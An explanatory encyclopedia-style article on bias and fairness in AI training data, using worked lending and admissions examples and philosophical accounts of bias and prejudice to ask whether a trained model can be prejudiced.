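# Bias and Fairness in AI Training Data: What Impartial Treatment Means and How It Differs from Prejudice

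## How a model learns from its training data

Research on bias and fairness in artificial intelligence (AI) training data examines how a model can learn from examples to treat people or groups unequally, and when that treatment is wrong. A model is a program whose behaviour comes from fitting examples, whereas older software followed hand-written rules. Training data includes bank records, web pages, photographs and people's ratings of a model's answers. Most of these examples record what people once did, wrote or decided, so a model can pick up unequal treatment that no engineer intended.

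The academic study of algorithmic bias was well established by the late 1990s, according to Abeba Birhane's entry on the subject in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Wider debate began in 2016 over COMPAS, a tool that many US courts and prisons use to estimate how likely a person is to commit another crime. The news site ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly marked black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Defenders of the tool answered that people with the same score were equally likely to reoffend in both groups. Both statements were true, and the way a model uses its data helps explain how they could be.

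### A lending example

Suppose a bank has kept records on ten past borrowers. The figures are invented.

| Borrower | Group | Income (thousands) | Years in current job | Repaid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 52 | 6 | yes |
| 2 | A | 47 | 3 | yes |
| 3 | A | 31 | 1 | no |
| 4 | A | 44 | 8 | yes |
| 5 | A | 28 | 4 | yes |
| 6 | B | 39 | 2 | yes |
| 7 | B | 26 | 1 | no |
| 8 | B | 33 | 5 | yes |
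| 9 | B | 24 | 2 | no |
| 10 | B | 41 | 1 | no |

Each row is an example. Income and years in the job are features, the facts about a borrower that the model may use. The last column holds the label, the recorded answer that the model learns to predict. "Group" stands for a trait such as race or sex, and the bank keeps that column out of the model.

Learning here means finding a rule that predicts the labels from the features. One possible rule adds one point for each thousand of income and *w* points for each year in the job, and predicts repayment when the total exceeds a cutoff *c*. With *w* = 1 and *c* = 40, the rule is wrong about three borrowers. It predicts default for borrowers 5 and 8, who had each been in their job for years and repaid, and repayment for borrower 10, who had been in the job for one year and defaulted. Giving more weight to years in the job corrects these errors,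 and with *w* = 10 and *c* = 55 the rule matches all ten labels.

A learning program makes such corrections automatically, in many small steps. Most current AI models are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple connected units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that during training, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, or "weights", when the network makes mistakes. The bank's rule has one weight, while a large network has billions.

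The bank can now predict the label of a new applicant. Someone who earns 48 thousand and has spent one year in the job gets 58 points, and so a loan. But a different rule, which predicts repayment for anyone who earns more than 25 thousand and has at least two years in the job, also matches all ten records. Using that rule, the bank would reject the same applicant. Because both rules match the records, the choice between them depends on an assumption in the learning program, which computer scientists call an inductive bias.

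Many models give a probability instead of a yes or no, and this changes what it means for a prediction to be right. When a phone checks whether a face belongs to its owner, its answer is right or wrong at that moment. By contrast, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Algorithmic Fairness* points out that a score of 0.7 for reoffending can be accurate if seven in ten of the people who receive it go on to reoffend, even though a particular one of them never does.

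The last term, base rate, means the share of a group that has the outcome in question. In this table, four of the five borrowers in group A repaid and two of the five in group B did, so the base rates of repayment are 80 and 40 per cent. The points rule doesn't use the group column, but because its predictions match the labels, it still predicts repayment for four people in A and two in B. Five borrowers per group are far too few to support any claim about a wider population, and even a reliable base rate does not show why the groups differ or what the bank should do about it.

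### How developers make a language model

Training a language model, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, starts with pretraining. Each example is a stretch of text, and its label is the next token (a word or piece of a word). Nobody has to write these labels because the text already contains them.

The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training penalises it by −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Suppose "the nurse said that" occurs a hundred times in the training text, followed by "she" 80 times and "he" 20 times. A model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has an average penalty of 0.69. If it gives "she" a probability of *q* and "he" 1 − *q*, the average penalty is −0.8 ln *q* − 0.2 ln(1 − *q*), which reaches its minimum of 0.50 at *q* = 0.8. Pretraining therefore pushes a model towards the frequencies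 in its text, whether the 80 cases of "she" reflect the make-up of the profession or only the habits of the people who wrote about it.

Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model" with a broad store of information. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists more than ten trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images for Claude Opus 5, which the company released in July 2026. The material comes from crawls of the public web, licensed collections, printed texts, conversations that users allowed the company to use, and the output of other AI models. The summary gives sizes only in broad bands and does not name any of the private datasets. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that openness about training data is limited and inconsistent across the industry. Outsiders can seldom check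 whether a model's training text was lopsided, though they can usually test the model itself.

A base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers put it through post-training, which usually begins with demonstrations. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines this step, supervised fine-tuning, as training on pairs of a prompt and a response, again by predicting the next token. The released collection of demonstrations for OLMo 2, whose developers published its data, contains 939,344 prompts. The collection is tiny compared with a pretraining corpus, but it shapes how the model answers everything.

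Developers next train the model on raters' preferences. A rater compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a number *r*. The usual formula sets the probability that a rater prefers answer *a* to answer *b* at 1/(1 + e^−(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ)). Two answers with equal rewards are equally likely to be chosen, while a lead of 2 means that raters should choose the higher-scoring answer about 88 per cent of the time. Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers receive higher rewards. A newer method, direct preference optimization, trains the language model on the pairs without a reward model. For mathematics or computer code, a fixed rule can often check the answer, so no rater is needed.

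Current systems combine these methods in what *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) describes as "increasingly elaborate training pipelines". For questions of bias, the change in the label from one method to the next matters most. The bank's label recorded an event, whether the money was repaid. In pretraining, the label is whatever somebody happened to write, and in preference training it is a rater's opinion of which answer is better.

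### Three evaluators and one applicant

In *Varieties of Bias*, Gabbrielle Johnson (2024) imagines a woman named Mary who applies to three graduate programmes in mathematics. Mr. T, who handles her first application, has published books arguing that women are by nature worse than men at abstract thought, and he rejects her. Ms. O, at the second programme, sincerely professes equality between the sexes, but Mary strikes her as less suitable. Ms. O never spells out her reasons and could not defend them if questioned. The third programme uses MatGPT, which also rejects Mary. MatGPT is a program that learned from records of past students which of them went on to successful careers in mathematics.

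MatGPT measures how closely an applicant resembles the successful students in its records, most of whom are men. It contains no statement about women. Johnson gives no figures, but suppose the records hold 20 successful students, 18 of them men, and MatGPT compares applicants with them on five features, one of which is sex. Mary and a male applicant, Mark, each match the past students on an average of three of the other four features. On sex, Mark matches 18 of the 20 and Mary matches 2. His average similarity is (3 + 0.9)/5 = 0.78 and hers is (3 + 0.1)/5 = 0.62, so a cutoff of 0.7 would admit only Mark.

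MatGPT can reject Mary even when the women in its training data have no worse a record than the men. Suppose the programme had accepted 30 men, of whom 18 succeeded, and only two women, both of whom succeeded. The base rate of success is then 60 per cent for the men and 100 per cent for the women. Two people are too few to prove anything about women in mathematics, but their record gives no reason to reject Mary. MatGPT rejects her because the data include so few women.

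All three evaluators start from the fact that Mary is a woman and end up rejecting her. Mr. T relies on an explicit belief, Ms. O on an association she is unaware of, and MatGPT on a measure of similarity and a lopsided set of records. These differences plainly matter for the remedy. Somebody could argue with Mr. T about his books, whereas changing MatGPT's verdicts means changing its records or the way it compares people. It is much harder to settle whether the differences also matter for calling an evaluator prejudiced or for saying that it wronged Mary.

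### Treating like cases alike

A natural charge against all three is that they treated Mary differently from men who were just like her. The charge relies on an old maxim of justice, that like cases should be treated alike. Aristotle discusses it in Book III of the *Politics* (in English at the Internet Classics Archive). He writes that everyone agrees equals should be treated as equals, but that this leaves open the question "equality or inequality of what?" In his example, the best flute should go to the best player, even if another player is better born or better looking, because neither birth nor beauty improves anyone's playing. If any kind of superiority could justify a claim, he adds, being taller would be a reason to give someone more political rights.

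The maxim alone does not show that any of Mary's evaluators treated her wrongly. Mr. T can accept it and reply that Mary and Mark are not alike, because on his theory her sex is evidence about her talent. The theory may be false, but that objection is to a false belief and does not depend on the maxim. MatGPT comes closest to following the maxim exactly, because it treats applicants with equal similarity scores equally. Its measure of likeness is wrong, and the maxim does not provide another.

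Philosophers have long recognised this gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Equality* (2001) calls the principle empty until someone names the features that make two cases equal. Aristotle's more exact version, that shares should be proportional to whatever earns them, has the same gap because it doesn't specify what earns them. Philosophers also disagree about how much the principle requires. On one reading it requires only consistency, so a programme that rejected every woman under a published rule would satisfy it. On a more demanding reading, unequal treatment must be justifiable to the people it affects by objective features of the situation. This reading protects Mary better, but it also needs an account of which features count.

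Birhane's entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes "individual fairness", an idea from Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, which requires that similar individuals receive similar outcomes. Formally, for any two people *x* and *y*, the difference between the model's treatment of them may not exceed the distance *d*(*x*, *y*) between them. The formula doesn't specify *d*, so anyone using it to test a model must first choose how to measure similarity. Two loan applicants may be close if a bank measures distance by income and years in the job, but far apart if it also counts family wealth.

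Both sides of the COMPAS dispute applied the maxim that like cases should be treated alike, but they differed on which cases were alike. ProPublica compared defendants who did not go on to reoffend and found that the black defendants among them were more likely to have received a high-risk score. The tool's defenders compared defendants with the same score and found that they were equally likely to reoffend regardless of race.

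People can disagree about whether two cases are alike even when the difference between them seems plain. Suppose a bank refuses a black applicant and accepts a white one, and explains that the black applicant earns less. On one view, the difference in income makes the cases unlike. But some philosophers hold that social position, including lower income, is part of what race is. On their view, the two applicants may be alike, and by citing income the bank has cited part of race.

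Fairness also sometimes seems to call for something other than the maxim. Airports screen every passenger's bags although passengers do not all pose the same risk, and many people consider this uniform treatment of unlike cases fair. Thomas Kelly, whose argument Johnson reports, denies that like cases must always be treated alike. A donkey midway between two identical bales of hay has to favour one or starve. An admissions office with one place and two equally good applicants is in much the same position.

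### Being worse off than others, and worse off than one is owed

Suppose Mary learns that all three programmes also rejected every man who applied. She can no longer complain that men did better, but she may still say that her work was good enough for a place, or that nobody read it properly.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg drew the distinction behind these complaints in 1974. A comparative complaint is that a person fared worse than others did. A non-comparative complaint is that a person fared worse than they were owed, however others fared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Justice* illustrates this with a pie. Deciding how large a slice John should get ordinarily requires knowing who else has a claim to the pie. But if someone has already promised John the whole pie, the promise alone determines what he is due.

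The two kinds of justice can conflict. If five scholars deserve an honour and a university may award only three, honouring three of them wrongs the other two by comparison. Honouring nobody treats all five equally but gives them less than they deserve. Some writers use "fairness" only for comparative matters and "justice" for the rest. US constitutional law makes a roughly similar division between equal protection and due process.

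A test that compares error rates between groups can detect only comparative wrongs, where one group is treated worse than another. A lending model that was equally inaccurate for every group would pass, but the creditworthy people it rejected would still have a grievance.

Coincidences in training data can give people grounds for complaint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on algorithmic fairness gives the example of loan records in which every borrower named Jamila happens to have defaulted. A model could learn from these records that the name predicts default, and a bank using it could deny a loan to a new applicant named Jamila who would have repaid. Her complaint doesn't depend on a comparison with another group, at least if the name has no link to race or any other protected trait. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that such arbitrariness is not a moral problem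 in itself, since she can try another bank, but that it becomes one when every bank turns her away. That could happen if all the banks bought the same model, or different models trained on the same records.

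## What bias is

People use the word "biased" for COMPAS, for MatGPT and for a bank that refuses everyone named Jamila, though these cases have little in common. In *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022), excerpted in Princeton Alumni Weekly, the Princeton philosopher Thomas Kelly traces the word to lawn bowls in the 1500s, where it was a technical term. Makers weighted one side of each ball with lead, and this "bias" made the ball roll in a curve. Later uses mostly keep the idea of a steady pull away from some path, but scholars disagree about what the right path is and whether the pull has to be bad.

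Their definitions classify four cases differently. One is a loaded coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Another is a random glitch that alters a single applicant's credit record and leads a bank to refuse her a loan. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum discuss a glitch of this kind in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), along with a fault in the Patriot, the system that US forces used against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. The Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second and converted the count to seconds by multiplying it by a stored value of one tenth. A tenth has no exact binary form, so the stored value was too small by about one part in a million. After the computer had run for 100 hours, the calculated time was a third of a second behind, long enough for a Scud to travel more than 500 metres. A battery at Dhahran that had run for about that long failed to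 intercept a Scud that killed 28 Americans.

The remaining case comes from a review of Kelly's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. A basketball referee misunderstands one rule. When a defender moves sideways into an attacker's path and they collide, the foul is on the defender, but this referee always calls it on the attacker. He makes this mistake equally often against both teams.

### Statistical bias

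In statistics, bias is a property of a method of estimation. A biased method gives estimates that are off on average, however many samples one draws:

bias = E[estimate] − true value

E, the expected value, is the average over all possible samples, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose 60 per cent of a bank's possible customers would repay a loan, and the bank estimates this rate from five customers drawn at random. It might find that only two of the five repay and estimate the rate at 40 per cent, but the estimates average 60 per cent over all possible samples, so the method's bias is zero. If the bank samples only people with savings accounts, 75 per cent of whom repay, the bias is 15 percentage points, and a larger sample from the same pool will not reduce it.

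A careless method can still give an accurate result by luck. A review of Kelly's book in Public Discourse (2023) describes a pollster who interviews a thousand people in one small Californian city that happens to mirror the whole country. The review calls this a biased process with an unbiased outcome. By the formula, whether the process is biased depends on how we describe it. Sampling this particular city has no bias, while sampling whichever city is convenient probably has some.

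Statisticians sometimes accept a bias to get better estimates. *AI biases as asymmetries* (Waters and Honenberger, 2025) explains that a method's estimates can miss because they lean one way, which is bias, or because they scatter from sample to sample, which is variance. The average squared error is the squared bias plus the variance. With five customers and a true repayment rate of 60 per cent, the bank's simple method has no bias and a variance of 0.6 × 0.4/5 = 0.048. If the bank adds two imaginary customers to every sample, one who repays and one who defaults, its estimates average (3 + 1)/7, or 57 per cent, which is a bias of about −3 points. But the variance falls to 0.024 and the average squared error to 0.025, about half its previous value.

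Adding the imaginary customers helps because it pulls every estimate towards 50 per cent, and the true repayment rate is not far from that. If 95 per cent of customers repaid, adding them would more than double the error. Waters and Honenberger make the general point that only a suitable bias improves accuracy, and that a method with less bias and no more variance would be better still.

Bias is measured against a true value, so one has to state what that value is. Suppose a loaded coin has a 60 per cent chance of landing heads. The share of heads in a series of tosses is an unbiased estimate of that chance, but it has a bias of 10 percentage points if the true value is taken to be the 50 per cent a gambler assumes.

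### Departure from any standard

The formula covers only errors of estimation. *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (Danks and London, 2017) uses "bias" for deviation from any standard, whether statistical, moral, legal or social. It cites US figures showing that women made up 7.8 per cent of aerospace engineers and 97 per cent of speech and language pathologists. Both percentages differ from the share of women in the population. Whether either profession deviates from a moral standard depends on what its share of women ought to be, and on facts about the profession that the percentages do not show.

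Even a purely statistical definition of bias requires a choice of standard. A self-driving car trained entirely on Pittsburgh's roads may be unbiased relative to driving in Pittsburgh but heavily biased relative to driving in the United States as a whole.

Standards can also conflict, so that removing one bias creates another. Danks and London imagine a program that will help allocate health care. If the present allocation is unjust, the program's developers may train it on data that show the distribution they want instead of the existing one. This makes the program statistically biased, but its purpose is to avoid moral bias.

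A decision can also be called biased when the estimates behind it are statistically unbiased. In a dispute among psychologists, Joseph Cesario criticised experiments on bias by arguing that participants who act on a stereotype may be making no error from a Bayesian perspective, because they may be judging the odds correctly given what they know. Seppälä (2022), in *How should we understand "bias" as a thick concept*, replied that psychologists may still have an ethical reason to call such decisions biased, because they reflect illegal and morally condemnable discrimination. Suppose that 70 per cent of applicants from group A and 50 per cent from group B would do a job well, and that a recruiter knows nothing else about them. If she gives everyone in A a probability of 0.7 and everyone in B a probability of 0.5, her errors average zero in each group, so her estimates are statistically unbiased.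 But if she then hires only from A, she rejects every capable applicant in B because of their group.

The main objection to this definition is that it is too broad. Waters and Honenberger point out that every crime would be a bias, since it deviates from the standard of legal behaviour, and so would an athlete's failure to make a team. Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, narrow the definition to *systematic* deviation. This excludes the credit glitch and an athlete's one bad day, but it still includes a career burglar, who breaks the law regularly and whom nobody would call biased for that.

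### Systematic and unfair

Friedman and Nissenbaum defined the word more narrowly. They called a computer system biased if it discriminates systematically and unfairly against some people in favour of others. Discrimination is unfair if the system denies people something good, or assigns them something bad, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. A program that refuses credit to people who have often failed to pay their debts discriminates systematically but not unfairly. It is biased if it also marks people down for having an ethnic surname.

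They used the glitch and the Patriot to show that a system is biased only if it discriminates both systematically and unfairly. In their version of the glitch, the applicant has an Italian surname, but the fault could have affected anyone and is no more likely to affect her again. The bank has treated her unfairly, but the system is not biased. If the fault had affected every surname with an accented letter, the system would have been biased, even if no programmer had meant any harm. The Patriot's error was systematic, and people died because of it, but it didn't treat anyone unfairly compared with anyone else.

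This definition fits what most people fear from AI models, but it means nobody can establish a bias without first settling what is fair. Two auditors could agree on every measurement of a lending model and still disagree about whether it is biased, because one thinks income is a reasonable ground for refusing a loan and the other does not. The definition also excludes loaded coins and the statistician's harmless −3 points.

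### Departure from a genuine norm

Kelly's account falls between the last two. He holds that bias involves a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. The norm may be moral, or it may concern belief, such as the norm of believing what the evidence supports. Public Discourse illustrates the idea with a criminal court, which ought to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Honest mistakes and faulty evidence will sometimes lead to wrong verdicts. These are bias only if they form a pattern, as they do when a judge thinks that defendants of a certain race are probably guilty.

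The account explains why arguments about bias so often go unresolved. In *Bias, norms, introspection, and the bias blind spot*, Kelly observes that people accused of bias tend to reply that the accuser is the biased one. If each side has its own view of the correct standard, each will see the other as systematically departing from it. A biased act also need not be wrong, all things considered. In a case retold in Public Discourse, a referee learns that terrorists will murder his family unless he fixes a basketball final. He ought to fix the game, even though his calls would be biased.

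Several of the objections concern people who make regular mistakes. A pupil might always leave out the zero in long division and get 12 instead of 102 when dividing 612 by 6. The pupil departs systematically from a standard of correctness, but nobody would call it bias. Johnson gives the example of someone who always pronounces "Gödel" as "girdle". The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls the referee who misunderstood the rule incompetent but not biased. Kelly had discussed an incompetent referee too, but that referee's mistakes were random and so raised no difficulty.

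Kelly accepts that long division and mispronunciation look like counterexamples, but replies that he is offering what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called an explication. An explication replaces a loose everyday concept with a sharper one that is more useful for theory, and it may depart from ordinary usage at the margins. The reviewer doubts that these departures are marginal, because Kelly's account counts many regular mistakes as bias. For example, people who regularly argue "if it rained, the street is wet; the street is wet; so it rained" commit a fallacy, and on Kelly's account their reasoning is biased.

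Kelly's remarks about symmetry are more useful. He observes that bias typically involves failing to treat like cases alike, in whatever respect matters in the context. The pupil who gets every division wrong favours no number over another. The referee treats the teams alike, which would explain why he seems unbiased. Waters and Honenberger turn this observation into a full definition of bias as any violation of a symmetry standard that the context makes relevant. But the referee treats attackers and defenders very differently. If one team attacked the basket far more often than the other, his mistake would lead him to call far more fouls against it, and its supporters would call him biased. So anyone using this definition still has to say which symmetry is relevant.

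Kelly handles the loaded coin by distinguishing two senses of "bias". The pejorative sense expresses criticism, and the non-pejorative sense, which applies to coins and dice, does not. Berker argues in *Comments on Kelly* (2025) that this distinction doesn't protect Kelly's account from counterexamples, and that there is reason to doubt that the word has a non-pejorative sense at all. Kelly's reply, *In Defense of Bias* (2025), gives a view of what non-pejorative biases are and denies that everyone who uses the word without criticism is misusing it.

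Scientific usage supports Kelly's claim that the second sense exists, since a statistician who reports a bias of −3 points is not criticizing anything. It is less clear that the distinction helps with the counterexamples. A teacher marks the pupil's 12 as wrong, and a fallacy is a fault in an argument, so both seem open to criticism in a way that a biased coin is not.

### What settles a question the evidence leaves open

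Louise Antony and Gabbrielle Johnson begin with a problem about learning. *The Importance of Being Partial* (Antony 2022) states that any finite amount of data is consistent with infinitely many hypotheses. Philosophers call this underdetermination, and three data points are enough to show it.

Suppose a bank finds that customers who have spent one, two and three years in their jobs have average savings of 2, 4 and 6 thousand. It wants to predict the savings of customers with four years. If *t* is the number of years, one rule is

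savings = 2*t*

and another is

savings = 2*t* − (*t* − 1)(*t* − 2)(*t* − 3).

The product in the longer rule is zero when *t* is 1, 2 or 3, so both rules match the data exactly. At four years the product is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, so the short rule predicts savings of 8 thousand and the longer one predicts 2 thousand. Multiplying the product by any other number gives another rule that fits the data, and for any fourth-year figure, some rule in this family predicts it.

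The three data points do not favour the short rule, though almost everyone would choose it. The choice depends on an inductive bias, as it did with the two lending rules that matched the same ten records. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that no program can generalise without one, and his examples include knowledge of the subject, a preference for simplicity, and analogy with things already learned. A program with no inductive bias could repeat the bank's three figures but could not predict a fourth. Waters and Honenberger caution that the argument shows only that a learner needs some bias. A program's bias could just as well favour a rule that is wrong about every new customer, which would make the program no better than one that made no predictions.

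On the functional account, bias in general is whatever leads to one conclusion when the evidence fits several. Antony says that bias is how people come to know anything, and gives the example of children, who master a language by about the age of four from far too little evidence to fix its grammar. Johnson's example is a shaded circle on a page, which can look like a bump, a hollow or a flat patch of ink, because the light reaching the eye fits all three. The visual system picks one by assuming that light comes from above. This is usually true, though the opposite assumption would work better for a deep-sea animal living above glowing cracks in the sea floor. Johnson argues that a social stereotype has the same role, leading all three of Mary's evaluators from her sex to a guess about her mathematical ability.

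Biases in this sense are not bad in themselves. Antony compares them to a bent coin, which is fine to use in a magician's act but dishonest to use in a betting game whose players think the coin is fair. She argues that when human biases do harm, they are operating in the wrong circumstances. This leaves open which circumstances are wrong, and Johnson accepts that the functional account needs a further theory to separate good biases from bad ones.

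Kelly's *In Defense of Bias* objects that many typical cases of bias are not best understood as involving underdetermination. The referee whose family is in danger seems to be such a case. He sees that there was no foul but blows his whistle anyway, so the evidence did not leave the question open for a bias to settle. Johnson has tried to reconcile the two accounts by treating failures of symmetry as responses to underdetermination. This fits the donkey between two identical bales but not the referee.

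The five accounts give these verdicts on the four cases:

| Bias is … | Loaded coin | One-off glitch | Patriot clock | Referee with one rule wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| expected estimate minus true value | yes, if the true value is 50% | no, if glitches raise scores as often as they lower them | yes | yes for the number of attackers' fouls; no for the gap between the teams |
| deviation from any standard | yes | yes, unless the deviation must be systematic | yes | yes by the rule book; no by equal treatment of the teams |
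| systematic and unfair discrimination | no | no | no | no, as between the teams |
| systematic departure from a genuine norm | yes, without criticism | no | yes, taken literally | yes, taken literally |
| what settles an open question | only in the loose sense of a tendency | no | no | only if he is guessing at what he could not see |

### Naming the standard

Much of the disagreement in the table disappears once somebody specifies what the coin, clock or referee should match. The same is true of AI models. Fazelpour and Danks discuss models that predict which students will succeed at a university, and note that the same code may be unbiased at one university and biased at another. The measure of success matters too. First-year grades may count against minority students who face extra difficulties that year, in which case second-year grades would be fairer to them. Danks and London conclude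 that anyone who alleges bias has to specify the standard, and Waters and Honenberger would also require a reason to think that departing from it is undesirable.

A moral standard of bias needs more defence than a statistical one. *Public justification and normatively meaningful bias* (2025) points out that in politics and campaigning, people who call an algorithm biased are usually demanding that its owners correct it, compensate those it harmed or limit its use. The paper argues that the dominant accounts of bias presuppose an egalitarian view of justice, which reasonable people may reject, and that it is wrong to press such demands on those people on that basis. An egalitarian could answer that people who reject the demands are also relying on a contested view. The paper's argument has little force against purely statistical charges of bias, which can be shown to be true without a theory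 of justice.

The charge "this lending model is biased" is incomplete because it can mean different things. It may mean that the model underestimates one group's repayment rate by five percentage points, which the bank can check against its records. It may mean that the model uses a fact about applicants that the law forbids lenders to use, in which case the evidence is the model's inputs and the text of the law. Or it may mean that the bank should not hold low income against people whose income is low because of past discrimination. The bank could accept every figure behind this last charge and still dispute it, so more data about its borrowers would not settle the argument.

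## What prejudice is, and whether a model can have it

A lending model is biased if it departs from some standard. The word "prejudiced" usually adds a claim about the mind behind a judgment. A loan officer who misreads a table and underestimates one group's repayment rate has made a mistake, but people would call the officer prejudiced if the estimate came from contempt for the group, or if no evidence could change it.

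### Resistance to evidence

The psychologist Gordon Allport proposed a test for prejudice in *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954). Everyone sometimes judges too early, but a person who drops the judgment when the facts contradict it is not prejudiced. *On Prejudice* (Vinten, 2025) quotes Allport's statement that prejudgments become prejudices "only if they are not reversible when exposed to new knowledge".

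According to *Prejudice in Testimonial Justification* (Boncompagni, 2021), the philosopher Miranda Fricker defines prejudice against a social group as a widely held, disparaging association between the group and some attribute. On her definition, the association also resists counterevidence because of "an ethically bad affective investment". Contempt would be an example. Fricker holds that people are typically at fault for this resistance.

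Fricker separates prejudice from honest error with the case of Solomon, a character invented by Nomy Arpaly. Solomon grows up in an isolated farming community and believes that women are not half as competent as men at abstract thinking. He has never met a woman who engaged in it, the library's books on such subjects are all by men, and the men he knows agree with him. Fricker regards his belief as an honest mistake. Solomon then goes to university and studies alongside women who are good at abstract thinking. If he keeps his belief there, she says, it is irrational and a prejudice.

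Boncompagni thinks bad feeling does not fully explain why people like Solomon dismiss evidence. In the screenplay of *The Talented Mr. Ripley*, Marge tells Mr. Greenleaf that Ripley may have killed his son. She is right, but he replies that there is female intuition, and then there are facts. On Boncompagni's account, Greenleaf's prejudice works as a rule about what counts as evidence, so he never weighs what she says. A king raised to believe the Earth began at his birth would dismiss carbon dating in the same way, because he would think the carbon had appeared when he did.

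### Can evidence justify a prejudice?

The philosopher Endre Begby rejects the traditional account and defines a prejudice as a negatively charged stereotype about a group, however a person came to hold it. In *Prejudiced Belief* (2021), he argues that a person's evidence can justify such a belief. People have to rely on what their families and schools tell them, and someone whose teachers present a prejudice as fact may have little other evidence. McKenna's *Prejudice*, a review of Begby's book of the same name, describes the example of Jonny, who sees mostly boys in his maths class and often hears from teachers that boys are better at maths. Jonny could reasonably ignore the makeup of one class because the sample is tiny, but what his teachers tell him is harder to dismiss.

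Begby also argues that Solomon's belief can rationally survive contrary evidence. Most prejudices are loose generalisations, like "ducks lay eggs", which is true even though male ducks lay none. So one brilliant woman does not refute his belief. The people who teach a prejudice may also warn that outsiders will deny it, and anyone with good reason to trust the teaching may have good reason to trust the warning. Begby accepts that Solomon would have to give up his belief after meeting enough capable women.

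How many capable women Solomon would have to meet before he should change his mind depends on how he meets them. Suppose he is 95 per cent sure that only one woman in ten is good at abstract thinking, and the only alternative he considers is one in two. If he met women at random, meeting a capable one would be five times as likely under the alternative. The first would lower his confidence to 79 per cent and the second to 43. But universities select their students, and if his admits only people who are good at abstract thinking, he should expect every woman there to be capable under either hypothesis. Their ability would then give him no reason to change his mind. The number of women there would be better evidence. So Begby is right that Solomon could keep his belief at university, at least for a while, without reasoning badly.

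Vinten defends the traditional account, partly with an argument from M. Giulia Napolitano about generalisations. "American barns are red" means only that many are, whereas "Sea turtles are long-lived" describes the nature of turtles and stays true although many die young. Napolitano argues that a prejudice like Solomon's resembles the claim about turtles, because it implies that women are by nature worse at abstract thought. Solomon will therefore meet more relevant evidence than Begby allows. At university he can learn that many disciplines long excluded women, which would explain why his library had no books by them. Napolitano concedes that this does not rule out a rational prejudice.

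Another objection is that Begby's definition counts the wrong people as prejudiced. Thomas Kelly considers the claim that men are more violent than women. Under Begby's definition, someone who accepts this claim on solid evidence is prejudiced, because they hold a negative stereotype about men, while someone who dismisses the evidence because they want the sexes to be equally peaceful is not. In ordinary usage, the second person is prejudiced and the first is not. The definition also leaves out prejudice against one person, such as a groundless belief that Smith is bad.

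Vinten agrees with Begby that a person can rationally hold a negative stereotype, but denies that such a stereotype is a prejudice. His usage is closer to the ordinary one, and it distinguishes Solomon on the farm from people who refuse to listen. The choice of definition matters more for AI. A model would need only a stereotype to be prejudiced under Begby's definition. Allport's would also require the model to resist evidence, and Fricker's would require that resistance to come from a bad feeling.

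### The argument that a model cannot be prejudiced

The Brussels Times' *Is AI racist?* (2026) reports two opposing answers. Patrick Charlier, who directs Belgium's public anti-discrimination body, Unia, had told a broadcaster that artificial intelligence "can be racist". Hugues Bersini, a professor of computer science at the Université libre de Bruxelles, disagreed. He said that being racist involves taking a position or having negative feelings towards foreigners, and that AI "has neither feelings nor intentions". He said it reflects human beings, who produced its data and wrote its algorithms. He added that calling AI racist absolves the developers, whom he considers the only ones truly responsible.

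A common argument along these lines has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Prejudice requires an attitude towards a group, such as a belief or a feeling.
2. A trained model has no attitudes.
3. So a model cannot be prejudiced, and any slant in its output only reflects its data.

Fricker's definition supports the claim that prejudice requires an attitude, but other definitions require less. The psychologist Rupert Brown, whom Vinten quotes, also counts negative behaviour towards people because of their group as prejudice. Begby observes that a stereotype can govern what people do even when few of them believe it. Renée Jorgensen gives the example of couples who reject the traditional division of labour but follow it anyway, because mothers and fathers get different parental leave and pay. Charlier's remark makes sense if "racist" can describe a practice or its results as well as a state of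 mind.

The claim that models have no attitudes is plausible for feelings but less clear for beliefs. Some philosophers hold that believing something largely means being disposed to talk, reason and act as if it were true, and models are disposed to produce some answers and not others. Bersini himself told the newspaper that AI "develops a certain conception of the world". Vinten cites Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that only a living human being, "and what resembles (behaves like) a living human being", can be said to see or be conscious. A chatbot resembles a human being in conversation but in little else, so the remark does not settle whether it can have beliefs.

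Even if both premises are true, it doesn't follow that a model's slant only reflects its data. MatGPT's rejection of Mary came partly from how it measured similarity. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* that language models can also form new biases by trying options and learning from the results. For example, suppose a program assigns jobs to two equally able groups, and the first worker it tries from one group happens to fail. If it then gives every job to the other group, it will never get the results that could correct its mistake.

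Even a slant that reflects its sources can still be a prejudice. Solomon's belief reflected his library and his neighbours. On the traditional account, this excuses him only until he encounters better evidence. Someone who says that a model merely reflects its data has explained where its slant came from, but still has to show that the model would respond to correction differently from Solomon.

### Direct and indirect questions

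Researchers can test whether a model judges groups differently, although experiments cannot settle what an attitude is. The results depend on how researchers question the model.

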